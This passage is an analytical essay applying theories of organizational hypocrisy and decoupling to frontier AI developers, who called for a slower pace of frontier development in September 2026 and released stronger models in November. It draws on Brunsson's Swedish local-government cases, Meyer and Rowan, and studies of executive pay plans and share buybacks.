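# Organizational hypocrisy and the gap between what AI companies say and do

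## Conflicting demands on AI developers and the idea of decoupling

In organization theory, organizational hypocrisy is a mismatch between what an organization says, what it formally decides and what it does. Scholars developed this and related ideas by studying schools, hospitals and town councils, which have to satisfy many groups at once. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are a newer and unusual case because they warn the public about their own product.

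On the morning of September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading AI companies must improve their models more slowly. By evening, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly backed the idea, according to Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Within ten weeks, two of the four companies had released stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, wrote that it performs much better than any earlier Anthropic model. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it called "our new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model scored 5.2 points above its predecessor on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost,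 according to OpenAI figures cited in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

### Whose support a developer needs

A frontier AI developer ("developer") is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes frontier models as large general-purpose systems that can handle the most complex tasks. Training them is expensive, and a developer needs outside resources and the approval of others to do it.

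That makes it an ordinary organization in one respect. Most organizations survive only while outsiders are willing to exchange money, goods, services or people with them, as the organization theorist Nils Brunsson wrote in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*. Outsiders support organizations that seem to share their values, but those values often conflict. Brunsson's example is an industrial company that must earn high profits while also providing many jobs and good working conditions and polluting little. An AI developer has at least six constituencies, or groups whose support it needs. The last column of the table marks the demands that it cannot fully meet at the same time.

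| Constituency | What it supplies | What it demands | Clashes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Money | Growth and a profitable share offering | Safety advocates, over speed |
| Customers | Revenue | Stronger, cheaper models with few restrictions | Safety advocates, over speed; governments, over restrictions |
| Staff | Skill | A way to slow development; for some, a slowdown now | Governments, over the race with China |
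| Governments | Permission to operate | Controls on dangerous abilities, and a lead over China | Customers, over restrictions; staff and rivals, over the race with China |
| Safety advocates | Credibility | Outside checks, and a slower or halted frontier | Investors and customers, over speed |
| Rivals | Restraint, if it is mutual | The same restraint in return | Governments, over the race with China |

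AI developers face a familiar conflict over speed. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for share offerings that might break records, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Customers were getting better and cheaper models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises a lower price and output up to 30% faster. No company can keep up this pace and also satisfy Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

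Not all investors lose from a slowdown, though. In *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들*, the Korean reporter 정 (2026) pointed out that a developer that trains fewer new models saves on training while still earning from those it already sells, which is useful just before a share offering. Altman postponed OpenAI's offering until after 2026, citing safety work. The same article notes that, according to the New York Times, the company had been considering a delay because of its valuation before talk of a slowdown spread.

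Customers and governments disagree about how tightly AI models should be restricted. A model that can find holes in software is useful to both security teams and criminals. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that reports of AI agents hacking real companies "should serve as a warning shot to us all". OpenAI tightened the cyber safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and conceded that they may get in the way of some customers' legitimate security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Anthropic has tried to serve both sides by selling one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable has strong safeguards and is open to all users, while Claude Mythos lacks them and is available only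 to organizations that Anthropic has approved. This eases the conflict but doesn't end it, because Anthropic still has to decide which organizations to approve.

The race with China is a harder problem, partly because the US government wants two conflicting things. In public the Trump administration has favoured deregulation and resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but in private its officials admit that they cannot leave the industry alone, and fear of cyberattacks led them to improvise regulation twice in one summer. A June 2026 executive order only asked developers to submit their most capable models voluntarily for security testing before release, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had signed a statement asking the same government to help build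 tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Preparing such tools need not reduce anyone's lead, though using them might. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that if American companies slow by more than their lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese projects will pull ahead.

Rivals supply a developer with nothing in ordinary competition, but they matter here because most proposals for slowing down depend on several companies doing it together. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, where both players do better if both hold back than if both press on, yet each does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. A developer that fully believed its own warnings could therefore find that if it slowed down alone, it would lose the market and the frontier would keep moving almost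 as fast as before. Whether developers face those payoffs is open to dispute. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objects to a coordinated slowdown altogether, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

### Meyer and Rowan on keeping structure and work apart

An organization in this position needs legitimacy, the general belief that it is proper and deserves support. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) built a theory of organizations around that need in *Institutionalized Organizations*, and much of the later work on organizational hypocrisy starts from their theory.

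They first distinguish an organization's formal structure from its daily work. Formal structure is the chart of offices and departments, along with the goals and policies that are supposed to link them. The standard explanation, which goes back to Max Weber, was that organizations have formal structures because such structures coordinate complicated work well. But field researchers kept finding organizations in which people broke the rules, decisions were not carried out, and inspections were too vague to guide the work. If formal structure does not control the work, there must be some other reason why nearly every organization has one.

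Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations adopt such offices and policies because outsiders expect them. Laws, professions, public opinion and the courts all reflect ideas about what a responsible organization looks like, and an organization that meets these expectations gains support whether or not its output improves. Meyer and Rowan call these shared ideas myths, meaning rules that people take for granted as the rational way to do something, whether or not anyone has checked the results. In one of their examples, organizations need safety rules and safety departments to avoid charges of negligence, and a No Smoking sign helps with that even if nobody enforces it.

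Practices that society considers proper may conflict with efficiency. A university that hires a Nobel laureate gains grants and reputation but gets less teaching for its money. A government curriculum prescribed for every school may not suit the pupils in a particular classroom. Different parts of society also disagree about what is proper, so an organization that adopts all of their ideas ends up with incompatible parts.

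Meyer and Rowan consider four ways an organization might resolve a conflict between outside expectations and its practical work, and they find a problem with each. An organization that rejects outside expectations loses a source of support and may be unable to prove that it is as efficient as it claims. One that follows the rules rigidly and shuts out everything else soon cannot manage its practical dealings. One that openly admits that its structure does not match its work destroys the legitimacy the structure was meant to provide. One that promises reform concedes that its present arrangements are not the proper ones. Developers who call for slower frontier development face this last problem, because the call implies that their own current pace is wrong.

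On this theory, organizations tend to decouple instead. They keep formal structure and daily work apart so that each can meet its own requirements. In a school, for example, outside rules cover who may teach, which subjects count and how the school classifies its pupils. The school follows these rules carefully and can show at any time that it complies. But it leaves what happens in the classroom to the teachers, as professionals, and plays down measures of how much anyone learns. "Schools produce students, not learning," as Meyer and Rowan put it. Hospitals similarly commit to treating patients and try to ignore data on how many they cure. If a head teacher compared each lesson closely with the official aims, the main result would be a public record of shortfalls. So decoupled organizations inspect themselves lightly, and the theory predicts that they will try to keep outside inspection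 light too.

Outsiders help sustain decoupling. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments mostly accept credentials at face value, since looking harder would be disruptive for them too. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence. They insist that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent". When teachers believe in the school, they work informally to make things turn out well, and they may do so because nobody supervises them closely. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organizations are good or bad for society overall.

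Their article illustrates its propositions and lists studies that might test them, but it contains no systematic data. Later researchers tested the propositions and also distinguished policies that nobody carries out from those that are put into practice but have no effect.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to vary with how easily outsiders can judge an organization's output. Customers and governments can inspect a car and condemn it, but they can't as easily condemn a high school graduate. An AI developer seems to resemble a car maker on capability and a school on safety. Its customers find out quickly whether a model writes working code, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the model is safe, or whether the company moved more slowly than it might have. If the theory applies, we would expect a developer to manage capability closely, manage safety more loosely, and be reluctant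 to invite inspection.

The idea of decoupling fits least well with AI companies' plans for outside inspection. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Organizations that fear inspection do not usually invite inspectors to work in their offices. But a commitment to admit inspectors is itself part of an organization's formal structure, and it is not yet clear how much the inspectors will see.

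### Three meanings of "hypocrisy"

Accusations followed the September statements almost at once. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argued that the same companies were accelerating their work on computing power and new models while calling for a slowdown, and inferred that their real aim was to keep their hold on the market. Neither accuser is neutral, which is a reason to examine their evidence but not to dismiss it. However, people use "hypocrisy" for several different charges, which need different proof.

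Plain inconsistency is the weakest charge. It means only that two statements, or a statement and an act, do not fit together. It implies nothing about motive, since people change their minds and misjudge what they can do. Even this charge is harder to establish against AI developers than the timing of their statements and releases suggests. Altman said in September that AI progress would go on being rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be". The release of a stronger model in November neither contradicts nor supports that statement, because outsiders cannot observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. Almost any pace of release is compatible with such a promise, so it is difficult to show that a company has broken it.

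An organization is hypocritical in Brunsson's technical sense when it responds to conflicting demands by saying what suits one group, deciding what suits another and producing what suits a third. To show that an organization does this, one has to connect its inconsistencies to those demands. No individual in the organization has to be inconsistent. Policy staff may sincerely call for slower frontier AI development while product staff, just as sincerely, prepare the next model for customers. The term does not by itself imply blame.

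Moral hypocrisy, in the ordinary sense, is professing a standard that one does not sincerely hold or does not apply to oneself. Sacks and the Global Times allege this kind of hypocrisy, and showing it requires evidence about sincerity or double standards. Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that honestly wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first, and a company that does not want that would refuse too, so a refusal does not show which kind of company it is. The dare is a better test of double standards, but only for a company that says each developer should slow down regardless of what the others do. Altman came close to that position when he said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

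An organization can be hypocritical in the technical sense, with an inconsistent record, even if everyone in it is sincere. An executive can also be a moral hypocrite at a company whose products match its policies.

The cause of the gap between AI developers' warnings and their conduct is a separate question from whether anyone, either a chief executive or the company itself, is to blame for it as a hypocrite. Conflicting demands might explain the whole gap without showing whether the people who manage it mean what they say.

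## Brunsson's view: hypocrisy as a way to satisfy rival demands

In Brunsson's account, an organization can win outside support in two ways. It can act, by producing goods and services that compete with what others offer. It can also reflect what outsiders think and want, so that rival groups each find some of their own views in it. Most organizations need to do both, but the arrangements that make them good at one make them bad at the other, and hypocrisy is one way they cope with this conflict.

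### Action organizations and political organizations

Brunsson's theory in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) starts from two pure types, the action organization and the political organization. A traditional manufacturer is close to a pure action organization, and a parliament is close to a pure political one.

An action organization depends on unity. It recruits people who share its goals or will at least work towards them, builds a common outlook through strategies and policy statements, and uses hierarchy to settle disputes. It focuses on solutions rather than problems. Its managers depart from textbook decision-making by considering only one option or a few, dwelling on the benefits, and sometimes adjusting their goals to fit the option they already like. Brunsson calls this irrational but useful, because people commit to a project more readily when nobody has just listed the alternatives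 and risks. The enthusiasm this produces also makes people slow to notice when something needs to change.

A political organization wins support by displaying disagreement. Voters send members of rival parties to a parliament because those members disagree, and the parties keep quarrelling in public. An opposition party can propose bold alternatives partly because nobody expects to carry them out. Problems suit such an organization better than solutions do, because people who would never accept the same solution can still discuss the same problem. Unsolvable problems are the most attractive, because nobody can reasonably demand that the organization solve them. Brunsson's examples include crime, drug abuse and death.

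Surprisingly, the political type also includes careful, rational deliberation. Stating objectives, comparing options and listing the drawbacks of each bring disagreements into the open. This may explain why many organizations put so much effort into budgeting even though researchers have found that it has little influence on where the money goes. The downside of deliberation is what Brunsson calls depression, a word he borrows from psychology. Members see problems without solutions and come to doubt that they can control events. They soon believe that their organization is incompetent, which makes it even harder to get anything done.

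A parliament can stay at the political end because it does not carry out complicated work itself, but a town council has to run the town as well as represent its conflicts. A manufacturer with union members on its board has to make products while answering to owners, employees and the state. Brunsson writes that this dilemma has no solutions, "only ways of dealing with the problem".

In 1986 Brunsson expected companies to become more political. They were coming to depend less on traditional markets and more on state agencies, and because the state makes inconsistent demands, a company that seeks its support has to reflect them. He also thought that becoming political helps an organization survive. A company that serves one narrow market efficiently is in trouble if that market disappears, whereas a political organization deals with problems, which often outlast solutions. Universities and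 churches have lasted for centuries, while traditional industrial companies have very short lives on average. AI developers fit this description in at least one respect, since they depend on the US government, which makes conflicting demands of them.

### The city that promised a school

Brunsson developed the theory from studies of Swedish local government. His main case is a city he calls Runtown, which he studied over eight years. Its voters wanted large public investments, but the city had only enough money for one.

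Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 possible investments and put a new school at the top. They talked about the school throughout the campaign and said the city would build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians drew up a new list that put the school next to last. A project the city had formally approved before the election came last. A month later, the council set a budget for the next year that left out both projects and included four others, two from the top of the new list and two from the bottom. Over the following year, the city carried out only one of the four, a new town hall.

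| What the city did | Type of output | Whose demand it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the school first and campaigned on it | Talk | Voters who wanted the school |
| Formally approved another project before the election | Decision | Supporters of that project |
| Drew up a new list with other projects at the top | Talk | Supporters of the projects that moved up |
| Put four projects in the budget | Decision | Supporters of those four |
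| Built the town hall | Action | People in the city government who wanted it |

The last column is partly inference. Brunsson says the projects reflected different interests, but he does not name the group behind each one. He hints that administrators wanted the town hall, because he uses it as an example of the projects they can choose to suit their own preferences when they are free of political debates and decisions.

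Brunsson counts this as a kind of success, though an ordinary observer would call it a broken promise or bad planning. A consistent city would have had to pick one project and openly refuse the supporters of the other 43. Runtown instead supported many projects in less than a year, most of them only in words. A weakness of this reading is that Brunsson doesn't report how the school's supporters reacted. If they felt cheated and withdrew their support, the talk didn't have the effect that the theory claims.

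The same article describes similar cases. Swedish municipalities faced demands to provide more services without raising taxes. A study by Björn Rombach found that they discussed becoming more efficient and made some budget decisions to do so, but never carried out any efficiency measures. Both services and taxes grew. Brunsson also notes that a liberal government, which took power in the late 1970s after 44 years of socialist rule, nationalized more of Swedish industry than any socialist government had. He suggests that a government can more easily act against its reputation because that reputation already reassures the people who would otherwise object.

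An organization can be hypocritical without any individual being inconsistent. In a budget process, some people argue for spending and others try to limit it. The budget is a compromise that may match nobody's position, and other people then decide how much of it to carry out. In Runtown, though, the same politicians ranked the school first before the election and next to last after it.

### Four ways of separating politics from action

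An organization that has to both argue and act can do the two separately. Brunsson found four ways local governments do this.

During the 1970s, Runtown alternated between periods of conflict and periods of unity, each of which ended because of the discontent it created. In periods of conflict, its politicians debated and voted, but the city did almost nothing. For example, it decided to construct a building and then decided not to. In periods of unity, the politicians sounded one another out, compromised and got projects moving, until they became frustrated at having so few chances to disagree in public.

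Politicians can fight over some issues and seek agreement on others. They can safely fight over tax rates or welfare payments because a majority vote is normally enough to put the result into effect. City planning needs the cooperation of many people over a long time, so politicians look for agreement first. Runtown waited seven years to expand. A majority always favored growing in some direction, but the direction kept changing, and work began only once almost everyone agreed.

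An organization can vary its behavior by environment, showing conflict to some outsiders and unity to others. Swedish councils negotiate with companies through special committees that meet in private, where politicians are expected to set aside party quarrels. Before an election, when they face an unorganized public, the politicians emphasize their differences. If residents form a strong pressure group or stage an occupation, the politicians may unite again and rely on their civil servants' expert arguments.

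An organization can satisfy rival demands by dividing them among subunits, so that one part argues while another does the work. In Swedish local government, the full council debates in public, smaller committees meet in private, and administrators carry out the work. The same person can behave differently in different settings. Some Runtown politicians supported decisions in the smaller governing body, where they wanted to get things done, and then voted against the same decisions in the council, where they thought their job was to show that people disagreed.

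Separation by subunit is the most familiar of the four, and the 1989 book bases advice to leaders on it. According to the summary in *Radical Institutionalism and Public Administration* (Skelley, 2000), leaders should keep their distance from the people who do the work. Leaders who stay close tend to come under their subordinates' control, and can then say only what matches the organization's actual work. Distant leaders can set unrealistic goals, which may inspire people to attempt more than they thought possible. They cannot honestly claim to control what their staff do, but they can accept responsibility for it, which gives the organization legitimacy.

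### Whether the decision comes first or last

Separation becomes harder when outsiders insist that decisions and actions match. The organization then has to connect its political side to its working side, and Brunsson distinguishes two directions this can take.

In implementation, the political side decides first and the administration is supposed to carry out the decision. This order leaves plenty of room for debate because the outcome is still open. But it is a weak way to get things done, since administrators who dislike a decision can often resist it.

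In legitimation, the administration first acts or decides what it wants to do, then persuades the politicians to pass a decision describing that. This leaves little to argue about, but the action is likely to happen because the people responsible for it already want it.

Brunsson therefore expects organizations to use legitimation when they care about a difficult action and want to be sure of it. He expects them to use implementation when an action is simple, such as paying out money, or when they consider it unimportant or do not want it. So a decision that nobody carries out may not be a failure from the organization's point of view. Brunsson suspects that researchers worry about such decisions more than politicians do.

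Brunsson (2007) argues in *The Consequences of Decision-Making* that decisions have other uses besides the familiar one of choosing what to do. They can also allocate responsibility and make an organization look legitimate, even if they lead to no action.

We can apply this distinction to an AI developer's safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. If the company sets its thresholds before it trains a model and stops when the model crosses one, it is implementing an earlier decision. If it finishes the model and then revises the thresholds so that it can release it, the revision serves to legitimate the release. The dates of the documents would help show which happened, though a company may also revise a threshold because it has learned that the old one was badly drawn.

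### The stronger claim: talk that takes the place of action

Brunsson's main claim in 1986 was that inconsistent demands produce inconsistent outputs. This leaves open whether an organization's words affect what it does. Runtown's politicians might have praised the school, dropped it and built the town hall for separate reasons, with each output satisfying a different group.

Brunsson hinted at a stronger claim in the same article, where he wrote that producing in one direction is easier when the organization has "a compensating ideology in another direction". *Timely Hypocrisy?* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2020) quotes a 2003 text in which he makes the claim explicit, writing that "Talk and decisions in one direction compensate for actions in the opposite direction", and that the same holds in reverse. On this view, speaking or deciding in favour of something makes an organization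 less likely to do it.

This idea is older than its name, reverse coupling, which comes from the essay *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* (2017). The essay uses the term for actions that counteract managers' ambitious talk and so compensate for it. People usually expect words to lead to matching deeds. Decoupling, as Meyer and Rowan described it, only loosens that link, while in reverse coupling the link remains but runs the opposite way.

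One of Brunsson's examples is an organization that sets up a council for gender equality because it is under pressure to treat women fairly. Everyone feels reassured that somebody is dealing with the matter and stops pressing, so the organization can postpone or drop the changes the council was meant to bring about.

The two claims have different implications for an AI developer that calls for slower frontier development and then releases a stronger model. On the 1986 claim, the call satisfies safety advocates and the release satisfies customers. If the company had kept quiet, it would have released the model anyway, with less approval from safety advocates. On the stronger claim, the call helped make the release possible, because without it worried employees might have objected and lawmakers might have pushed harder. Someone who wants slower development can welcome the call if the first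 claim is right, since the call does no harm, but should not reward the company for it if the second is right.

We can't tell from the Runtown case which claim is right. The city dropped a school it had promised, as reverse coupling predicts. But it could afford only one project out of 44, so it probably wouldn't have built the school even if no politician had mentioned it. To support the stronger claim, we would need evidence that the promise itself reduced the school's chances. Christensen and colleagues also object that Brunsson neglects talk that later turns into action.

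### Two oil companies and the Arctic refuge

Brunsson's main cases are public bodies, but the theory has also been applied to companies. In *Organized hypocrisy, organizational façades, and sustainability reporting*, Cho, Laine and colleagues (2015) used it to study two US oil companies during the national debate over drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska.

Cho and colleagues wanted to explain why companies publish reports on their environmental and social conduct. Earlier researchers had given two answers. According to signalling theory, the reports give investors useful and mostly accurate information. According to legitimacy theory, companies use the reports to manage their image. The evidence for each theory contradicted the other. Cho and colleagues proposed that companies respond to contradictory demands from society with contradictory outputs, so readers should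 not expect a report to match the rest of a company's conduct.

They sorted each company's outputs into Brunsson's three types. Talk was the written and spoken words in which a company presented its commitments and policies. Decisions were a special kind of talk that announced what the company intended to do, and actions were what it did to carry them out. They also borrowed the idea of an organizational façade, a symbolic front that members put up to reassure outsiders that the organization and its managers are legitimate. They concluded that sustainability reports have little prospect of becoming substantive as long as the contradictory pressures remain.

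In a second paper from the same project, the researchers compared companies' public statements on protecting the environment with their less visible political work in support of a bill to open the refuge to drilling. They found a sharp and persistent gap between the two (Cho, 2019, in *Sustainability Reporting*).

This comparison is a good model for studying other firms because it holds the issue constant. A firm can reconcile almost any conduct with a general commitment to the environment, but it can't easily reconcile a claim to protect wildlife refuges with support for a bill to drill in one. Researchers could make the same comparison using an AI safety bill that developers praise in public and lobby over in private.

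The oil studies provide limited support for Brunsson's explanation. A company that was simply deceiving the public would also say one thing in its reports and another to legislators, so the gap alone does not show that conflicting demands caused it. Cho's summary calls the companies' talk "cheap and deceptive", an accusation of moral hypocrisy that goes beyond Brunsson's definition. The 2015 study is better read as showing that Brunsson's categories can organize a firm's record than as testing his explanation.

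### How an AI developer might keep the two apart

Each of the four separations has a plausible counterpart at an AI developer. The examples below apply the theory and are not findings about any company.

A developer could separate politics from action over time by debating openly during a public controversy and uniting behind a release as it approaches. The September 2026 calls for a slowdown and the November releases happened in that order. But companies usually prepare a release well in advance, so staff were probably working on the November models while their chief executives were calling for restraint. If so, the companies separated politics from action more by dividing them between parts of the organization than by doing them at different times.

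Separation over issues would mean that a company allows argument about questions it cannot settle alone, such as what an international agreement on AI should contain, but expects quiet agreement about the next training run. Staff could disagree about such questions for years without delaying anything. One sign of this would be employees who speak freely about treaties and laws but never about release dates.

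Like the Swedish councils, a developer might also show disagreement to the unorganized public and unity to organized partners. When employees of leading developers signed the 2026 statement on tools for slowing AI development, the public could see that some people at these companies were worried about the pace. A large business customer negotiating a contract would more likely meet a sales team with one agreed position.

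The fourth separation, between subunits, would keep policy staff and safety researchers apart from the teams that train and sell the models. Most companies divide up their work, so separate teams alone are weak evidence of it. Better evidence would be whether the safety team can stop a release and whether it has ever done so. If it has, the company is not keeping its doubts apart from its work in the way Brunsson describes.

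These teams may also differ in mood, much as his two types do. People who build models have a target and can see their progress towards it, while people who study what could go wrong have a growing list of problems, some of which may have no solution. Constant exposure to the second group's doubts could sap the first group's energy, so a company that needs both has a reason to keep them apart even if it doesn't want to deceive anyone. But separating them would also keep the warnings away from the people best placed to act on them.

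### Does the theory excuse everything?

A critic might say that the theory excuses every organization. If conflicting demands make hypocrisy normal, no company can be at fault for it, and a chief executive who breaks a promise can blame those demands.

Explaining conduct does not justify it, and Skelley credits Brunsson with clearly separating what he observes from what he recommends. The theory also leaves organizations more freedom than the critic supposes. Brunsson warns against assuming that conflicting demands lead automatically to any particular response, and he describes several ways to avoid the conflict. An organization can specialize in a niche where everyone it depends on wants roughly the same thing, or it can try to change what outsiders expect. It can also ally itself with politicians and officials who share its interests and join them in confronting the rest of society. An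 AI developer could, for instance, stop competing at the frontier and sell smaller models, though it would lose much of its revenue and influence. Cho and colleagues go further than Brunsson when they say that contradictory pressures require companies to be hypocritical. A company that had alternatives and chose hypocrisy because it was more advantageous is still responsible for that choice.

Skelley's criticism is more convincing when it addresses Brunsson's advice. In his 1989 book, Brunsson recommends that leaders keep their distance so that talk and action can differ. According to Skelley, he suggests that when outsiders notice the difference and demand reform, leaders change formal structures, rules and ideologies but leave the action alone. A manager could use this advice to avoid change. Skelley also finds a "fatalistic conservatism" in Brunsson's later work with Johan Olsen on why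 reforms seldom change organizations.

Another criticism is that the theory fits any conduct. One can call a company an action organization if its words match its actions and a political one if they don't. Since real organizations are always a mixture of the two, it is hard to see what a company could do that would count against the theory. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because it consists largely of case studies that Brunsson interpreted in light of his own hypotheses. Skelley considers this evidence slim and thinks Brunsson would agree.

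The charge is fair when someone applies the labels after the fact. It is weaker when they first identify the demands from evidence other than the company's behaviour, then predict where the inconsistencies should appear. The theory implies that a company's words and actions should match best where its constituencies agree and worst where they conflict. For example, all of an AI developer's constituencies presumably want it to keep criminals from stealing its models, so its words and actions should match better on security than on speed. If they matched equally badly on both, incompetence or general dishonesty would be a better explanation than conflicting demands.

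Reverse coupling is the claim that a commitment lowers the chance of the action it describes, so evidence could more easily contradict it. The claim is false for developers that promise a precaution if they then take it more often than similar developers that promised nothing. Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation, because comparable companies are scarce and those that make a promise may have been more willing to take the precaution from the start.

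## The decoupling view: policies adopted for show and policies that miss their purpose

Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations keep formal policy apart from daily work, but they did not measure how often this happens or what an organization gains by it. Two business professors, James Westphal and Edward Zajac, found a setting where outsiders could check whether a policy was carried out. Large US companies tell their shareholders when they adopt a new executive pay plan, and the same documents show whether anyone has received an award under it.

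### Incentive plans without incentives

In the 1980s, large investors complained that chief executives ran companies for their own benefit. One popular remedy was the long-term incentive plan, which pays executives in shares or cash if the company meets performance goals over several years. Chief executives had reason to dislike these plans, which made their pay less certain. A company could satisfy both sides by adopting a plan and then making no awards under it.

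Westphal and Zajac studied 570 of the largest US corporations in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994). A substantial number adopted long-term incentive plans for their chief executives but used them little or not at all. This was most common at companies with powerful chief executives and at those that had been performing badly.

Westphal and Zajac (1998) next tested whether the tactic worked. *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* followed 408 companies and found 197 new plans. In 102 cases the company made no awards. Where companies did make awards, these averaged 26% of an executive's total pay. The table shows excess returns on the shares over the two days ending when the company mailed its announcement. An excess return is the actual return minus the return expected from companies with similar market risk. About half of the announcements said the plan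 would align executives' interests with shareholders'.

| What the company did | All plans | Plans with the shareholder explanation | Plans without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made awards | 1.85% | 2.15% | 1.44% |
| Made no awards | 2.13% | 2.83% | 1.37% |

Once Westphal and Zajac controlled for other differences between the companies, plans with and without awards did about equally well with investors. A company's explanation for its plan mattered more than the awards did, and the gains were still there a year later. It is surprising that the awards mattered so little, because companies usually announced a plan and its first awards in the same mailing, so a careful reader could have noticed when the awards were missing. Westphal and Zajac suggest that investors did not know that a plan without awards at the start would never have any. Each investor was also trying to guess how the others would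 react.

After adopting an incentive plan, even an empty one, companies were also less likely to make other changes that investors were asking for and that are harder to fake, such as appointing a board chair other than the chief executive. The study's estimates imply that the odds of such a change were about 56% lower after a plan without awards and 66% lower after a plan with them, compared with companies that had adopted no plan.

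This is better evidence for reverse coupling than Brunsson's story of the Swedish city and its school, because it compares many organizations that made a commitment with others that did not. But it concerns a related reform, not the one the company had promised. Plans that companies carried out also discouraged board reform at least as much as plans they didn't, so reassuring investors seems to have held reform back, whether or not the reassurance was justified. A chief executive with enough power to escape a pay plan may also be able to block a new chair. Westphal and Zajac adjusted for the board's earlier power, but only through indirect measures such as how much stock the outside directors owned.

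### Buybacks that companies did not complete

In a share buyback, a company returns cash to its shareholders by buying its own stock. The board approves a number of shares but usually sets no date, so the company can announce a large program and buy very little. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, examined programs at 412 large US companies. They measured the degree of follow-through in each of the five years after a company adopted a program by dividing the number of shares it bought by the number it could still have bought. On average, companies had left 57% of the shares in their earlier programs unbought.

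Companies bought back less when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured this power partly by whether the chief executive also chaired the board and how many directors had joined under that chief executive. Companies also bought back less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had neglected their own buybacks or incentive plans. So did companies with their own history of empty incentive plans. These effects were stronger under powerful chief executives. The pattern suggests that leaders learn from experience and from one another that they can announce a policy without carrying it out, and that they do so when nobody can stop them. A shortage of money does not easily explain the pattern, since the study controlled for cash flow and debt.

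Westphal and Zajac also cite evidence that share prices rose after companies announced buyback programs, even ones they did not carry out. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) reports that investors reacted badly to buyback announcements until the mid-1980s and favorably afterwards, as beliefs about good management changed.

The finance professor David Ikenberry describes "phantom" buyback programs as rare in *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009) and says that most programs have sound economic motives. This is compatible with Westphal and Zajac's findings, because Ikenberry means programs that companies never planned to pursue, while Westphal and Zajac counted every share that a company left unbought. A company that bought 40% of its target would add to their measure of decoupling even if its program was not a phantom. Their data show which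 companies fell short, but are weaker evidence that those companies planned to fall short from the start. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) found that some such gaps are intentional and others emerge without being planned.

### From neglected policies to ineffective ones

All of these companies failed to do what their policies described. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy-practice decoupling. They argue that researchers had overlooked means-ends decoupling, a more common and more serious problem in which an organization carries out its policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose. Nestlé, for instance, made substantial efforts to monitor child labor among its cocoa suppliers and to help the children it found, yet years later the system had not greatly reduced child labor on the farms.

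Meyer and Rowan had noticed both problems, writing of decisions that organizations do not carry out "or if implemented have uncertain consequences". Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, later found both among charities in the San Francisco area. Some wrote strategic plans and ignored them, while others followed their plans faithfully without any clear link between planning and their mission.

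Closer scrutiny tends to turn policy-practice decoupling into means-ends decoupling. An inspector can easily check whether a company has trained its staff, run a test or filed a report, but it is much harder to check whether those steps protected anyone. A company under inspection therefore has good reason to take the steps, even if they do little. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), a review of the research, describes this change. In one study it cites, the British police adopted part-time working as a policy, but the number of part-time posts rose only marginally.

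Bromley and Powell expect organizations in this position to grow more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main work. For example, organizations set up committees and offices to deal with auditors, and the audits take place but may have little to do with the organizations' core goals.

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to calling both problems decoupling. A company that adopts a policy for show does so to protect its legitimacy, and the policy will stop protecting it if outsiders look closely. A company whose policy does not work has a technical problem, and exposing it will not tell anyone how to do better. The objection is partly about the boundaries of a theory, but it also matters in practice. Publicity can shame a company into running a test it had skipped, but if the test is bad,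 someone has to invent a better one.

### When strict compliance makes results worse

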